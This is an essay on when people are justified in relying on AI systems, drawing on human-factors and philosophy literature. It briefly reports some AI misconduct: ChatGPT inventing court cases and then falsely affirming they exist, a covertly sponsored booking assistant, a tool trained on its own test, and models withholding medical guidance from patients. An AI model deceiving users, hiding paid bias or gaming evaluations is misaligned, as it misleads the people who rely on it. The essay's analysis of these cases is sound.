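# When reliance on an AI system is justified by its trustworthiness

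## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean for an AI system?

People rely on an AI system when they act on its output or leave a task to it. They do this with medical questions, legal drafts and computer code, and the systems are sometimes wrong. Whether the reliance is justified depends partly on the system and partly on the evidence the person had. Engineering psychologists have studied this question since the 1980s, when the machines were autopilots and control-room computers. Philosophers have a separate literature on trust between people. The two groups do not always mean the same things by trust, reliance and trustworthiness.

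Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, wants ibuprofen for a sore knee. He asks a chatbot whether he can take both. It replies that taking them together raises the risk of bleeding and that he should talk to a pharmacist first, so he doesn't take the ibuprofen.

Leaving it there is reliance, an action that anyone in the kitchen could have observed. Trust is an attitude, his willingness to depend on the chatbot even though it may fail him. He had some trust in it before he typed the question. Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot, how well it actually meets his needs on this task, regardless of how he feels about it.

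An AI system's trustworthiness depends heavily on the task. According to the 2026 review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) did well on common drug-interaction questions but failed on rare interactions and on guidelines that appeared after their training ended. Warfarin with ibuprofen is one of the most common combinations to ask about, but if the man next asks about a drug released last month, the same chatbot is much less trustworthy. Trustworthiness also depends on what the user needs. Another 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found that models often caught real interactions but also raised many false alarms. A false alarm means a phone call for a man at home, but it may take up the morning of a hospital pharmacist with forty prescriptions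 to get through.

Measuring actual trustworthiness requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone knows independently of the system. Researchers often have only a stand-in. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional tool, the UpToDate Drug Interaction Checker, as its reference for intensive-care patients. The man in the kitchen has no reference, only perceived trustworthiness, which is his own belief about how well the chatbot meets his need. He forms that belief from cues such as a confident tone, a friend's report or a test score in the news. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) stresses that actual and perceived trustworthiness can each be present without the other. Engineers can build a safe and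 reliable system, but they cannot program people's trust in it, because people base their trust on whatever impressions they get.

Trust and reliance can also occur separately. A person may trust a system but not use it because it is too much trouble to set up, or rely on one they distrust because they need advice at night, when every pharmacy is shut. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, and even weaker evidence that they rely on a system when they should. This last point is the main criticism in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice.

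### Misuse and disuse

Crossing the system's trustworthiness with the person's reliance gives four cases, two of them bad.

| | The person relies on the system | The person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is trustworthy for the task | Good: he skips the ibuprofen on sound advice | Disuse: he ignores sound advice and takes the tablet |
| The system is not trustworthy for the task | Misuse: he accepts an all-clear on a rare drug, where the chatbot is often wrong | Good: he sets the all-clear aside and rings a pharmacist |

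Misuse here means relying on an AI system more than its trustworthiness supports, and disuse means relying on it less than that. Writers on AI policy often use "misuse" for scams, weapons and other deliberate harm, but here it applies to honest users.

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation, which also examined the causes of each. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without thinking about the people left to supervise the machine. Concern about how people rely on automation is older. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when users of computer decision aids sometimes followed plainly wrong advice and people worried about the safety of nuclear plants.

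Most later work builds on the theory in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which draws together research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. It describes pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for a day or more until the ship ran aground. By contrast, it also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

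Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, and factors such as workload or the person's confidence in their own skill can affect whether it leads to reliance. For example, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which operators left the automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

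In Lee and See's account, people base trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. For the man with the sore knee, performance would be the chatbot's record on questions like his. Process would include whether it looked the drugs up in a current database or answered from its training alone. Purpose would include whether its makers meant it to give medical advice. A person can infer one kind from another, for instance a sound method from a long good record. Trust that rests on only one of the three tends to be fragile.

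They also distinguish several ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system. On a plot of trust against capability, the two match along the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse. Trust calibration moves people toward the diagonal by bringing perceived trustworthiness into agreement with actual trustworthiness. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability does. Someone who rates an excellent system seven out of ten and a dreadful one six has very poor resolution, even if the average is about right. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, as when the man believes the chatbot about warfarin but doubts it about last month's drug.

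The four boxes are a simplification, and Lee and See say the same of their own yes-or-no treatment of reliance. People can rely on a system partially, for example by skimming its output or checking one claim in five, and systems can be more or less trustworthy. How trustworthy a system needs to be depends on the decision.

### Appropriate reliance and justified reliance

Suppose the chatbot's answer had been wrong. Whether the man made a mistake in following it depends on whether one judges him by the result or by the evidence he had.

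Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experimenters like this standard because they know the correct answer to every test question and can count the errors. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Avoiding both requires discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis note that high agreement with a good system does not prove that a person has this ability, since someone who accepts everything will get good results from an accurate system without judging any of its answers.

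*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises an objection to the standard itself that is hard to answer. Under the standard, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome would have relied inappropriately. The standard also treats identical cases differently. Suppose an AI makes the same prediction for two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Following the AI was then appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although no one could have told them apart. Similarly, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is obviously sensible for the person to follow the AI when in doubt. Yet under the standard, doing so is inappropriate on the rare occasion when the AI errs.

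People with good scores can also have very different outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when, so they accept its answer in those cases and otherwise classify the image themselves. Avery ends up right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases, and Blake in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, and the gap comes from Blake's lower accuracy at the task.

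The paper itself proposes calling reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. It lists several kinds of information that could be used to estimate this, from the system's past record to the details of the case. For justified reliance, the relevant information is the person's own evidence, and reliance is justified when it is well founded on that evidence. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, define justified trust in nearly the same way. They grant that what matters in the end is whether the system deserves the trust, but people have only their evidence to act on. They use "justified" to mean permitted, not required, so the man may have good reason to follow the chatbot and still do nothing unreasonable by ringing the pharmacist instead.

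Whether reliance is justified doesn't depend on whether the answer turns out to be correct. Someone with good evidence that a system is excellent is justified in following its answer, even if that answer is wrong. Someone who takes drug advice from a horoscope app and happens to get a correct answer has relied appropriately but without justification. Whether someone has misused a system depends on how their reliance compares with the system's actual trustworthiness. If a system gives one bad answer in 100,000, a person who accepts that answer has over-relied by the experimenters' count but has not misused the system.

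Reliance on a trustworthy system can still be unjustified. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, imagine a prankster who plants false evidence that a trustworthy person is untrustworthy. Anyone who sees that evidence ought not to trust the person, just as a belief can be true without anything to support it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines a stricter notion, warranted trust, as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If someone trusts a good chatbot because of its friendly manner, their trust is well placed but unwarranted, and they would also have trusted a bad chatbot with the same manner.

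### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would say that the man can only rely on his chatbot, not trust it. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues for this with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and he is counting on her to do it again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Both rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on.

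On the accounts that Hatherley draws on, the missing element is motive. Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their good will, as opposed to their habits. Russell Hardin held that I trust others only if I believe they take my interests into account because they are mine. He wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one that served his interests. Other philosophers hold that trusting people involves thinking that they ought to do what they are trusted to do, and blaming them if they do not. Hatherley notes that when a diagnostic system misses a disease, it makes sense to blame the designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor, but blaming the software seems misguided. On this view, we can rely on an accurate AI without trusting it, as we rely on the sun to rise.

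Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that we can have "object trust", such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute. He reserves interpersonal trust for people, because a person can betray us, whereas a parachute can only disappoint us. He argues that an informant must at least believe what they tell us to deserve interpersonal trust, and that generative AI believes none of what it produces because it understands none of it. He acknowledges that some dispute the claim about understanding, and his conclusion is only as strong as that claim.

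Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google, a maker of AI assistants, think the concept of trust applies to these systems, though they concede that crediting them with motives may be a category error. Mere reliance, in the philosophers' sense, suits things that behave with law-like regularity, and AI systems are often less predictable than that. They learn from data instead of following hand-written rules as older software did, their workings are opaque, and they sometimes act against the goals of their users or developers. Anyone who depends on one is therefore uncertain and vulnerable. That uncertainty is intrinsic to trust, since a person needs less trust when he has more evidence.

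This only partly answers Hatherley. Uncertainty may be necessary for trust, but it is not enough. A farmer depends on the rain and is uncertain about it, yet no one would say he trusts it. The reply's stronger claim is that trust in an assistant has two targets, the assistant and the company behind it. Companies have interests and make commitments, so if the chatbot's maker had secretly taken money to recommend a certain painkiller, the man would have a grievance against the company.

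Kelp and Simion offer a different defense of machine trustworthiness, based on function. They argue that an AI system, like a heart, has a function, so there are facts about what it should do. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfill its function. Critics object that YouTube's recommender could then be perfectly trustworthy while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy for keeping people watching. That seems right, but it also shows the limit of their account for users. A viewer who needs accurate news needs something the recommender wasn't designed to provide, and it is not trustworthy for that purpose.

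Psychologists mostly set aside the philosophical dispute over whether AI can be trusted. Everett and colleagues point out that people treat AI systems as trustable regardless. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* similarly prefers "trust" to "reliance" because people attribute intentions to these systems, even though the systems have none. The choice of word matters little for the narrower question of when to act on an AI's output. Hatherley agrees that people can rely on AI and that AI can be reliable. He is concerned about what patients lose when a machine replaces a doctor they could trust.

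Pritchard does raise a difficulty that remains after the change of vocabulary. He argues that generative AI fails even as an object of trust, because it can be highly reliable and still "unsafe", meaning that it could easily have gone wrong. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. Chatbots are like this, he argues, because they are indifferent to truth and can produce a fabrication at any point among accurate answers. The example may not show that we need a separate idea of safety, since a 1% chance of death is already reason enough to stay in the plane. Pritchard's practical advice is milder than his title suggests, since he thinks people can gain knowledge with generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them.

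## When is a person justified in relying on an AI system?

Reliance is justified when the person's evidence gives it a good foundation, but writers differ on what counts as a good foundation. Some look at the system and the company that makes it. Others look at how the person came to trust the system, or at whether the person can check the particular answer. Some philosophers of science doubt that the person needs any evidence, as long as the answer came from a reliable process.

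Four invented cases help distinguish these views. In each, the reader knows how good the system is, though the person relying on it may not.

- A tenant asks a cheap legal app how much notice her landlord must give her. The app gets about half of such questions wrong, but this time it is right. She knows nothing about it except its advertisement.
- An accountant buys a tool that reads figures off invoices because it scored 97% in a published test. He studied the report and confirmed that the test used invoices like his. He had no way of learning that the maker had trained the tool on those same invoices. On new ones it is right about 70% of the time.
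- A student accepts everything a chatbot tells him about history. The chatbot is right 99% of the time, and its maker has no stake in the answers. He has never checked one, and he would believe any other chatbot just as readily.
- A chemist asks a weak model to suggest catalysts. Nine suggestions in ten are useless, but she tests each one in the lab, and the tenth saves her weeks of work.

### What the assistant and its maker must be like

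Manzini and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy assistant. The assistant must be capable of doing what it is supposed to do and aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developer must be competent enough to build a capable assistant, and must have the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

An assistant can be capable without being aligned. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who sees her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. It might still be very good at booking flights. Misalignment can also be accidental. If a developer trains a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, its advice is likely to sound compelling but be unsafe.

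The conditions on the developer matter even if the assistant is capable and on the user's side. Manzini and colleagues argue that such an assistant needs a developer that is also capable and on her side. There is a practical reason too. The user will want to rely on the assistant next month as well, and the developer decides what goes into its updates, which may let it collect more of her data or make payments for her. The developer also knows far more than she does about what the system optimises for and which safety checks it has had.

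All four conditions concern the system and its maker, so someone could use a system that meets them without knowing it. Manzini and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses in which trust can be justified. In the first, the system is in fact trustworthy, and in the second, the person has good evidence for trusting it. They want users to have evidence about the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside regulation.

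The tenant's trust is justified in neither sense. Her app is not capable, and an advertisement is poor evidence because marketing often inflates what people expect of AI. The chemist's trust is justified in both senses, because she needs only an occasional good idea from the model and has seen it produce them. The accountant's evidence supports his trust, but the tool is not capable and its maker was careless or dishonest. The student's system deserves his trust, but nothing he knows supports that trust.

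The accountant's reliance might not be justified, even with the evidence he has, if a user needs evidence for all four conditions. He checked the tool's capability but assumed its maker's good faith. That requirement seems too strict for a tool that reads invoices, though it may be about right for an assistant that manages someone's savings.

### How trust must connect to the system

One way to deal with the accountant and the student is to require both conditions at once. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), a description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, which it also uses to train them. A short passage discusses when people may depend on AI for information and advice. People already depend on doctors and encyclopedias that they cannot easily check, and Anthropic thinks this is healthy if the source is suitably reliable and the person's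 trust is suitably sensitive to that reliability.

Anthropic sells access to Claude and gains when people depend on it, and the passage states aims with little argument for them. Even so, the two conditions work well together. The student's chatbot is reliable, but his trust is not sensitive to its reliability, because he would trust a bad chatbot just as much. The tenant meets neither condition. The chemist's model is right only one time in ten, but that is good enough for suggestions she will test anyway, and she would stop using it if it no longer gave her good ones.

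The accountant's reliance isn't justified, because his tool is unreliable. It is harder to say whether his trust was sensitive to the tool's reliability, because that condition has two readings. Anthropic gives the example of a person who has good reason to expect an encyclopedia to be accurate, and the accountant had good reason to expect the same of his tool. But if sensitivity means that he would have trusted a worse tool less, he fails this condition too. The maker had trained the tool on the test invoices, so its score would have stayed high however badly it read new ones.

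Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic adds a different kind of requirement, that a person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. It is different if they have said they want to improve. Similarly, if the student is studying history to learn how to weigh evidence, accepting every answer may be bad for him even when every answer is correct. This objection concerns the effect of the reliance on him, so it can apply even if he has excellent evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

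### Would the person stop if the system got worse?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* takes the stricter reading of sensitivity. It counts trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Trust based on a polished screen design fails this requirement. Such trust will still often be well placed, because a project with a large budget can pay for both good design and a good model.

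The requirement suggests a counterfactual test of whether the person would stop relying on the system if it got worse. The paper turns this test into an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how good it is by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. The paper describes work of this kind as underdeveloped, though it cites one experiment in which even data scientists put unwarranted trust in models.

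The tenant and the student fail the test because neither has looked at anything that depends on how good the system is. If their systems got worse, the tenant would see the same advertisement and the student would be just as credulous. The chemist passes because fewer of her catalysts would work if her system got worse. The accountant fails, even though he did everything a careful buyer could do.

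Trust can pass the test in two ways. One is through the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. This works only if the person can follow the reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A small decision tree (a model that works through a series of simple questions) may be easy to read, but it gives no grounds for trust to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

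The other justification for reliance is the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For an AI system, this means trusting whoever tested it, so the test must be one that the system could pass only by being good at the task. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a test can mislead if its answer key contains errors, its examples don't resemble the user's cases, its data is out of date, or its score measures something other than what the user needs. The accountant checked that the test examples resembled his invoices, but he could not see that the tool had been trained on those examples.

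What the system has to be good at depends on what the person is counting on it to do, which the paper calls a contract. In one of its examples, a model built to sort medical samples is too weak for that job, but it still shows researchers which attributes go together with a condition, and they can follow up those leads. The chemist has the same kind of contract with her model. A person can even have warranted trust in the answers of a model that does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. If an explanation shows that a credit-scoring model does well for some groups of applicants, a loan officer can trust it for those groups and ignore it for the rest.

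Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy, since it requires only that some change in the system could change the trust. Even the student would presumably give up on a chatbot that produced gibberish. It matters how large a decline must be before the person notices it, and which kinds they would notice. The accountant would see at once if his tool put the date in the column for the total, but he might never notice one misread digit in fifty. Far fewer people could tell that a chatbot had begun to invent references than could tell that it had stopped making sense.

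Passing the test also doesn't show that someone trusts a system the right amount. Suppose a person thinks a tool is right 95% of the time when it is right 75% of the time. If the tool's accuracy drops to 65% and the person lowers their estimate to 85%, their trust has fallen by the same 10 points but is still 20 points too high. In Lee and See's terms, it has good resolution and poor calibration.

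Someone other than the person relying on the system can notice the decline. A reader of an encyclopedia's entries on medieval Poland would probably not notice if they got worse, but historians would, and other people would hear about it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* allows for trust based on an expert's opinion, and Anthropic writes of an "epistemic ecosystem" in which people's trust in AI responds to whether it is warranted. So the student could have passed the test without checking any answers himself if he had chosen his chatbot because historians who do check such answers recommended it.

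### Whether the person can inspect the answer

A person may trust an AI system in general, but they rely on its particular answers, and a good system can give a bad one. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They focus on professional work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as law, medicine and hiring. They assume accuracy is required and add three conditions, which they call humility, access and resistance to epistemic injustice. Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing another.

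Humility means that the system tells the user the limits of its competence in a form the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user pushes back. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate its absence with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When others doubted that the decisions existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. The court sanctioned the lawyers. Karnatak and colleagues agree that the lawyers should have checked, but point out that ChatGPT failed twice, and that a test that scored only its first answers would have missed the false reassurance.

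Access means that the user can, in practice, inspect, question and contest the basis of an output. A list of sources may not be enough. Karnatak and colleagues draw on a study of three commercial legal research tools that attach sources to their answers. The tools gave false or unsupported material in response to between 17% and 33% of the queries. Some of it cited real cases that did not support the claim. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, which a lawyer can discard after looking them up and finding nothing. The lawyer has to read the real case, work out whether the passage is a binding ruling or a passing remark, and check that it is still good law.

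Resistance to epistemic injustice means the system does not discount what people know, or need to know, because of who they are. One example comes from IatroBench, a set of medical scenarios for testing whether AI models cause harm by withholding help. When researchers presented the same clinical facts as a doctor's consultation and as a patient's question, the models gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one scenario, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral.

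That is a fault in the models, but it bears less on justified reliance than humility and access do. The psychiatrist has no less reason to rely on the advice because a patient received less. The problem of reliance is the patient's, because the referral gives no sign that the model is holding anything back, and she may conclude that there was nothing more to say.

The tenant's app gives her an answer but no source, so she lacks access even though the answer is right. If the accountant's tool shows each figure next to the image of the invoice, he is in a better position than the earlier accounts suggest, because he can check any figure himself, whatever the published test reported. But the tool presents misread figures as confidently as correct ones, so it lacks humility. The accountant is a good example of what Karnatak and colleagues call misinformed deference, in which people attend carefully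 to signs of reliability that turn out to be misleading.

The student's case shows a gap in the framework. His chatbot might flag its doubts, cite good sources and accept correction, and he might ignore all of it. Karnatak and colleagues call this uninformed deference, accepting an output because doing so is easiest. Their conditions specify what the system has to offer, but justified reliance also requires the person to make some use of it. The chemist falls mostly outside their framework, which they say applies less well to low-stakes uses. Her lab also gives her a better check than any citation could.

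Karnatak and colleagues disagree about access with Anthropic, which thinks people can reasonably depend on a good source that they cannot easily verify. They disagree partly because they have different people in mind. A lawyer signs the document, and checking it is part of the job. The man who asked a chatbot about warfarin has no such duty and could not assess the pharmacology, although he can contest the answer by ringing a pharmacist. Where a company cannot disclose how its system works, Karnatak and colleagues would accept summaries of the evidence, or other ways to audit the system or challenge its output.

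### Does the person need evidence, or is a reliable process enough?

All these accounts require the person to do something, or at least to be in a position to. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, a view on which this may be unnecessary. They developed it for computer simulations, which are often "epistemically opaque", meaning that nobody can access and check every step that leads to the result. A programmer who knows the hardware could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no one could do this for a climate model. If people had to check every step before believing a result, scientists could never justifiably believe the results of a large simulation.

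Their solution adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck and is little evidence that the next will be good. The tenant's correct answer has the same problem. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

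They describe four sources of that reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether quite different models give the same result. One of their examples compares a model of an epidemic in Italy that simulates individual people with one that simulates populations linked by travel. The third is the record of past successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

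*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and shows why a good score does not establish reliability. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised noise the first time. Durán argues that these results still give no reason to believe that someone is a criminal because of their face. Researchers can manufacture a high score through their choice of data and settings, so the score has to be backed by scientific standards and knowledge of the subject.

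If the network really could pick out criminals among strangers 95% of the time, it is hard to see why a reliabilist would call belief in its output unjustified. Durán's stronger point is that the score gave little reason to expect such accuracy, and Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more diverse set of faces. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies reliabilism to AI evaluation of forensic evidence, notes that the theory tolerates occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

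People disagree about whether users need to see inside an AI system before they can justifiably believe its output, and, separately, about whether users need any evidence at all. Opacity is a strong argument that they don't need to see inside. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, interprets recent uses of computational reliabilism in AI as attempts to answer or get around the problem of opacity. But opacity does not settle whether users need evidence, because a test report like the one the accountant had read describes a system from the outside. Someone can require evidence from every user without requiring anyone to understand a neural network.

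The best argument for the reliabilist side of this second disagreement is that the demand for evidence has no natural end. Durán and Formanek give the example of Peter, who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he read it in an algebra textbook. On Goldman's theory he is justified because algebra is in fact reliable, and he does not have to show that it is. If he had to, he would need reasons for trusting the textbook, then reasons for trusting those reasons. Most of what people learn from schools, doctors and reference books would be unjustified. By the same standard, the student is justified in believing his chatbot.

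Those who think justification depends on evidence can reply with the case of a second accountant. He reads the same kind of report just as carefully, but his tool's maker kept the test invoices separate from the training data, and the 97% is genuine. If only the tool's reliability matters, the second accountant is justified and the first is not, though neither could have told which position he was in. The student would also be justified, despite being someone who would have believed a terrible chatbot. It seems wrong to count the student as justified but not the first accountant, who was more careful.

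Durán and Formanek partly concede to the view that justified belief requires evidence. They notice that Goldman's theory cannot explain why scientists validate their models, since on that theory a reliable model justifies belief whether or not anyone has validated it. So they hold that a researcher may believe the output of a reliable simulation without surveying it, but must give reasons if she claims that a particular verification procedure is reliable. The processes a simulation depends on must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that uses random numbers is unreliable if its random-number generator is faulty. They acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

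Reliabilists can reply that the careful accountant is excused, because he did nothing wrong, but not justified, because his belief had a bad source. They can add that evidence itself depends on reliability, since a published score is good evidence only if published scores tend to be right. If only a person's own evidence mattered, a company could make all its customers' reliance justified by faking its tests well enough. This seems to me the reliabilists' strongest point, because it applies even to people who reject the rest of the theory.

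In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) argues that a person's confidence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if a reliable way of assessing the system caused it. Ferrario treats perceived trustworthiness as a degree of this confidence, from 0 to 1. Designers set a minimum standard, and because conditions change after release, there is at any time some objective chance that a given copy of the system still meets it. A way of assessing the system is reliable if it tends to produce confidence close to that chance, so that |c − r| ≤ ε, where c is the confidence, r is the chance and ε is a small tolerance.

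Suppose several hospitals use copies of an AI that looks for fractures in X-rays, and after two years each copy has a 0.8 chance of still meeting the standard. With a tolerance of 0.05, a doctor whose confidence is 0.78 is close enough, but one whose confidence is 0.99 is not. The 0.78 is justified if it came from a sound method, such as studying recent audits, but a lucky guess would be accurate and unjustified. Ferrario also proposes a measure of how reliable an assessment method is. Each user gets a score of 1 − |c − r|, where c is the user's confidence and r is the actual chance. The two doctors score 0.98 and 0.81, which average 0.895. Dividing by 1 + ε, where ε is the tolerance, lowers the result more for looser tolerances and here gives about 0.85. In practice nobody knows r, so researchers would have to estimate it from evidence such as the system's past malfunctions and retrainings.

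This account handles the tenant well, because advertisements are a poor way to judge an app. The student is harder to assess, because the answer depends on which cases one counts. His habit of complete confidence gives accurate results with this chatbot while it remains good, so it looks reliable, but it is very unreliable across all the chatbots he might have used. The accountant's method is reliable if described as reading test reports carefully, but unreliable if described as believing reports from makers who train on the test. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that bases justification on reliable processes. Ferrario says that the account shares the limitations of others of its type and does not try to solve them.

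The table shows whether each person's reliance is justified on each account.

| | Tenant | Accountant | Student | Chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzini and colleagues, judged by the facts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manzini and colleagues, judged by the evidence | No | Yes, unless he also needed evidence of the maker's good faith | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* | No | No | No | Yes |
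| Karnatak and colleagues | No | No | Not unless he uses the means of checking | Mostly outside their scope |
| Durán and Formanek | No | No | Yes | She does not believe the suggestions, so there is no belief to justify |
| Ferrario | No | Depends on how one describes his method | Depends on which systems one counts | Yes |

The accounts disagree about the accountant and the student partly because they answer different questions. Whether the accountant behaved sensibly depends on what he could have known, and the evidence view is right on that question. Whether his books will be correct depends on the tool, however sensibly he behaved. His reliance was therefore justified, but it was also misuse, since he relied on the tool more than its trustworthiness supports. The student's reliance was unjustified but not misuse, and he could make it justified by finding out how well the chatbot does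 on history. The accountant had already done the equivalent, and he needed a test conducted by someone who had kept the invoices away from the maker.

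## How reliable must a system be for the decision at hand?

How accurate a system must be depends on how bad an error would be, what the person would do without the system, and how hard it is to check an answer. For example, the chemist did well with a model that was right one time in ten, while the accountant got into trouble with a tool that was right seven times in ten.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a formula for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It takes into account how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how serious each kind of mistake is. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a similar rule for medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is improbable enough, treat without testing if it is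 probable enough, and order a test only in between. Someone with an AI's answer can similarly accept it, check it first, or do the task themselves.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that the answer is right and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked can expect to lose (1 − p) × L, on average over many such decisions. Checking costs c, in time or money, and catches a share d of the errors. If catching an error avoids the whole loss, someone who checks can expect to lose c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worth it when

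(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average.

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and checking takes £5 worth of time. On average, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of what an error would cost, so it is worth doing only if an error would cost more than £125. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the check saves only 0.8% of that cost, and the threshold rises to £625.

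A man asks this chatbot, which is right 95% of the time, where to eat, and a bad recommendation would waste a £30 dinner. Checking the recommendation would save him £1.20 on average but cost £5, so it isn't worthwhile. A freelancer asks the chatbot whether she can deduct an expense on her tax return, and a wrong answer would cost her £2,000 in tax and penalties. Her expected loss is £100 if she accepts the answer, but only £25 if she first spends £5 worth of time on the tax office's guidance, with the £5 included. She would be better off skipping the check only if the chatbot were right more than about 99.7% of the time, whereas about 79% would be enough for the dinner.

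The loss can also depend on which way the answer is wrong. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. If the chatbot wrongly warns the man on warfarin against ibuprofen, his knee stays sore for longer, but if it wrongly tells him that the two are safe together, he could bleed. Even if the chatbot is equally accurate both ways, he can reasonably act on a warning at once but check with a pharmacist if it tells him the combination is safe.

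People have to apply the rule using their own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose a misread invoice costs the accountant £10, and a check costs 50p and catches 90% of misreadings. He believed his tool was right 97% of the time, so he expected to lose 30p an invoice without checking and 53p with checking. At the tool's real accuracy of 70%, he was losing £3 an invoice, and checking would have cut that to 80p. He was right not to check given his evidence, but given the tool's real accuracy he should have checked every invoice.

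Averages are also a poor guide to losses a person could not recover from. Many people reasonably pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim. For the same reason, someone may sensibly check an answer that could lead them to lose their home, even when checking isn't quite worthwhile under the rule.
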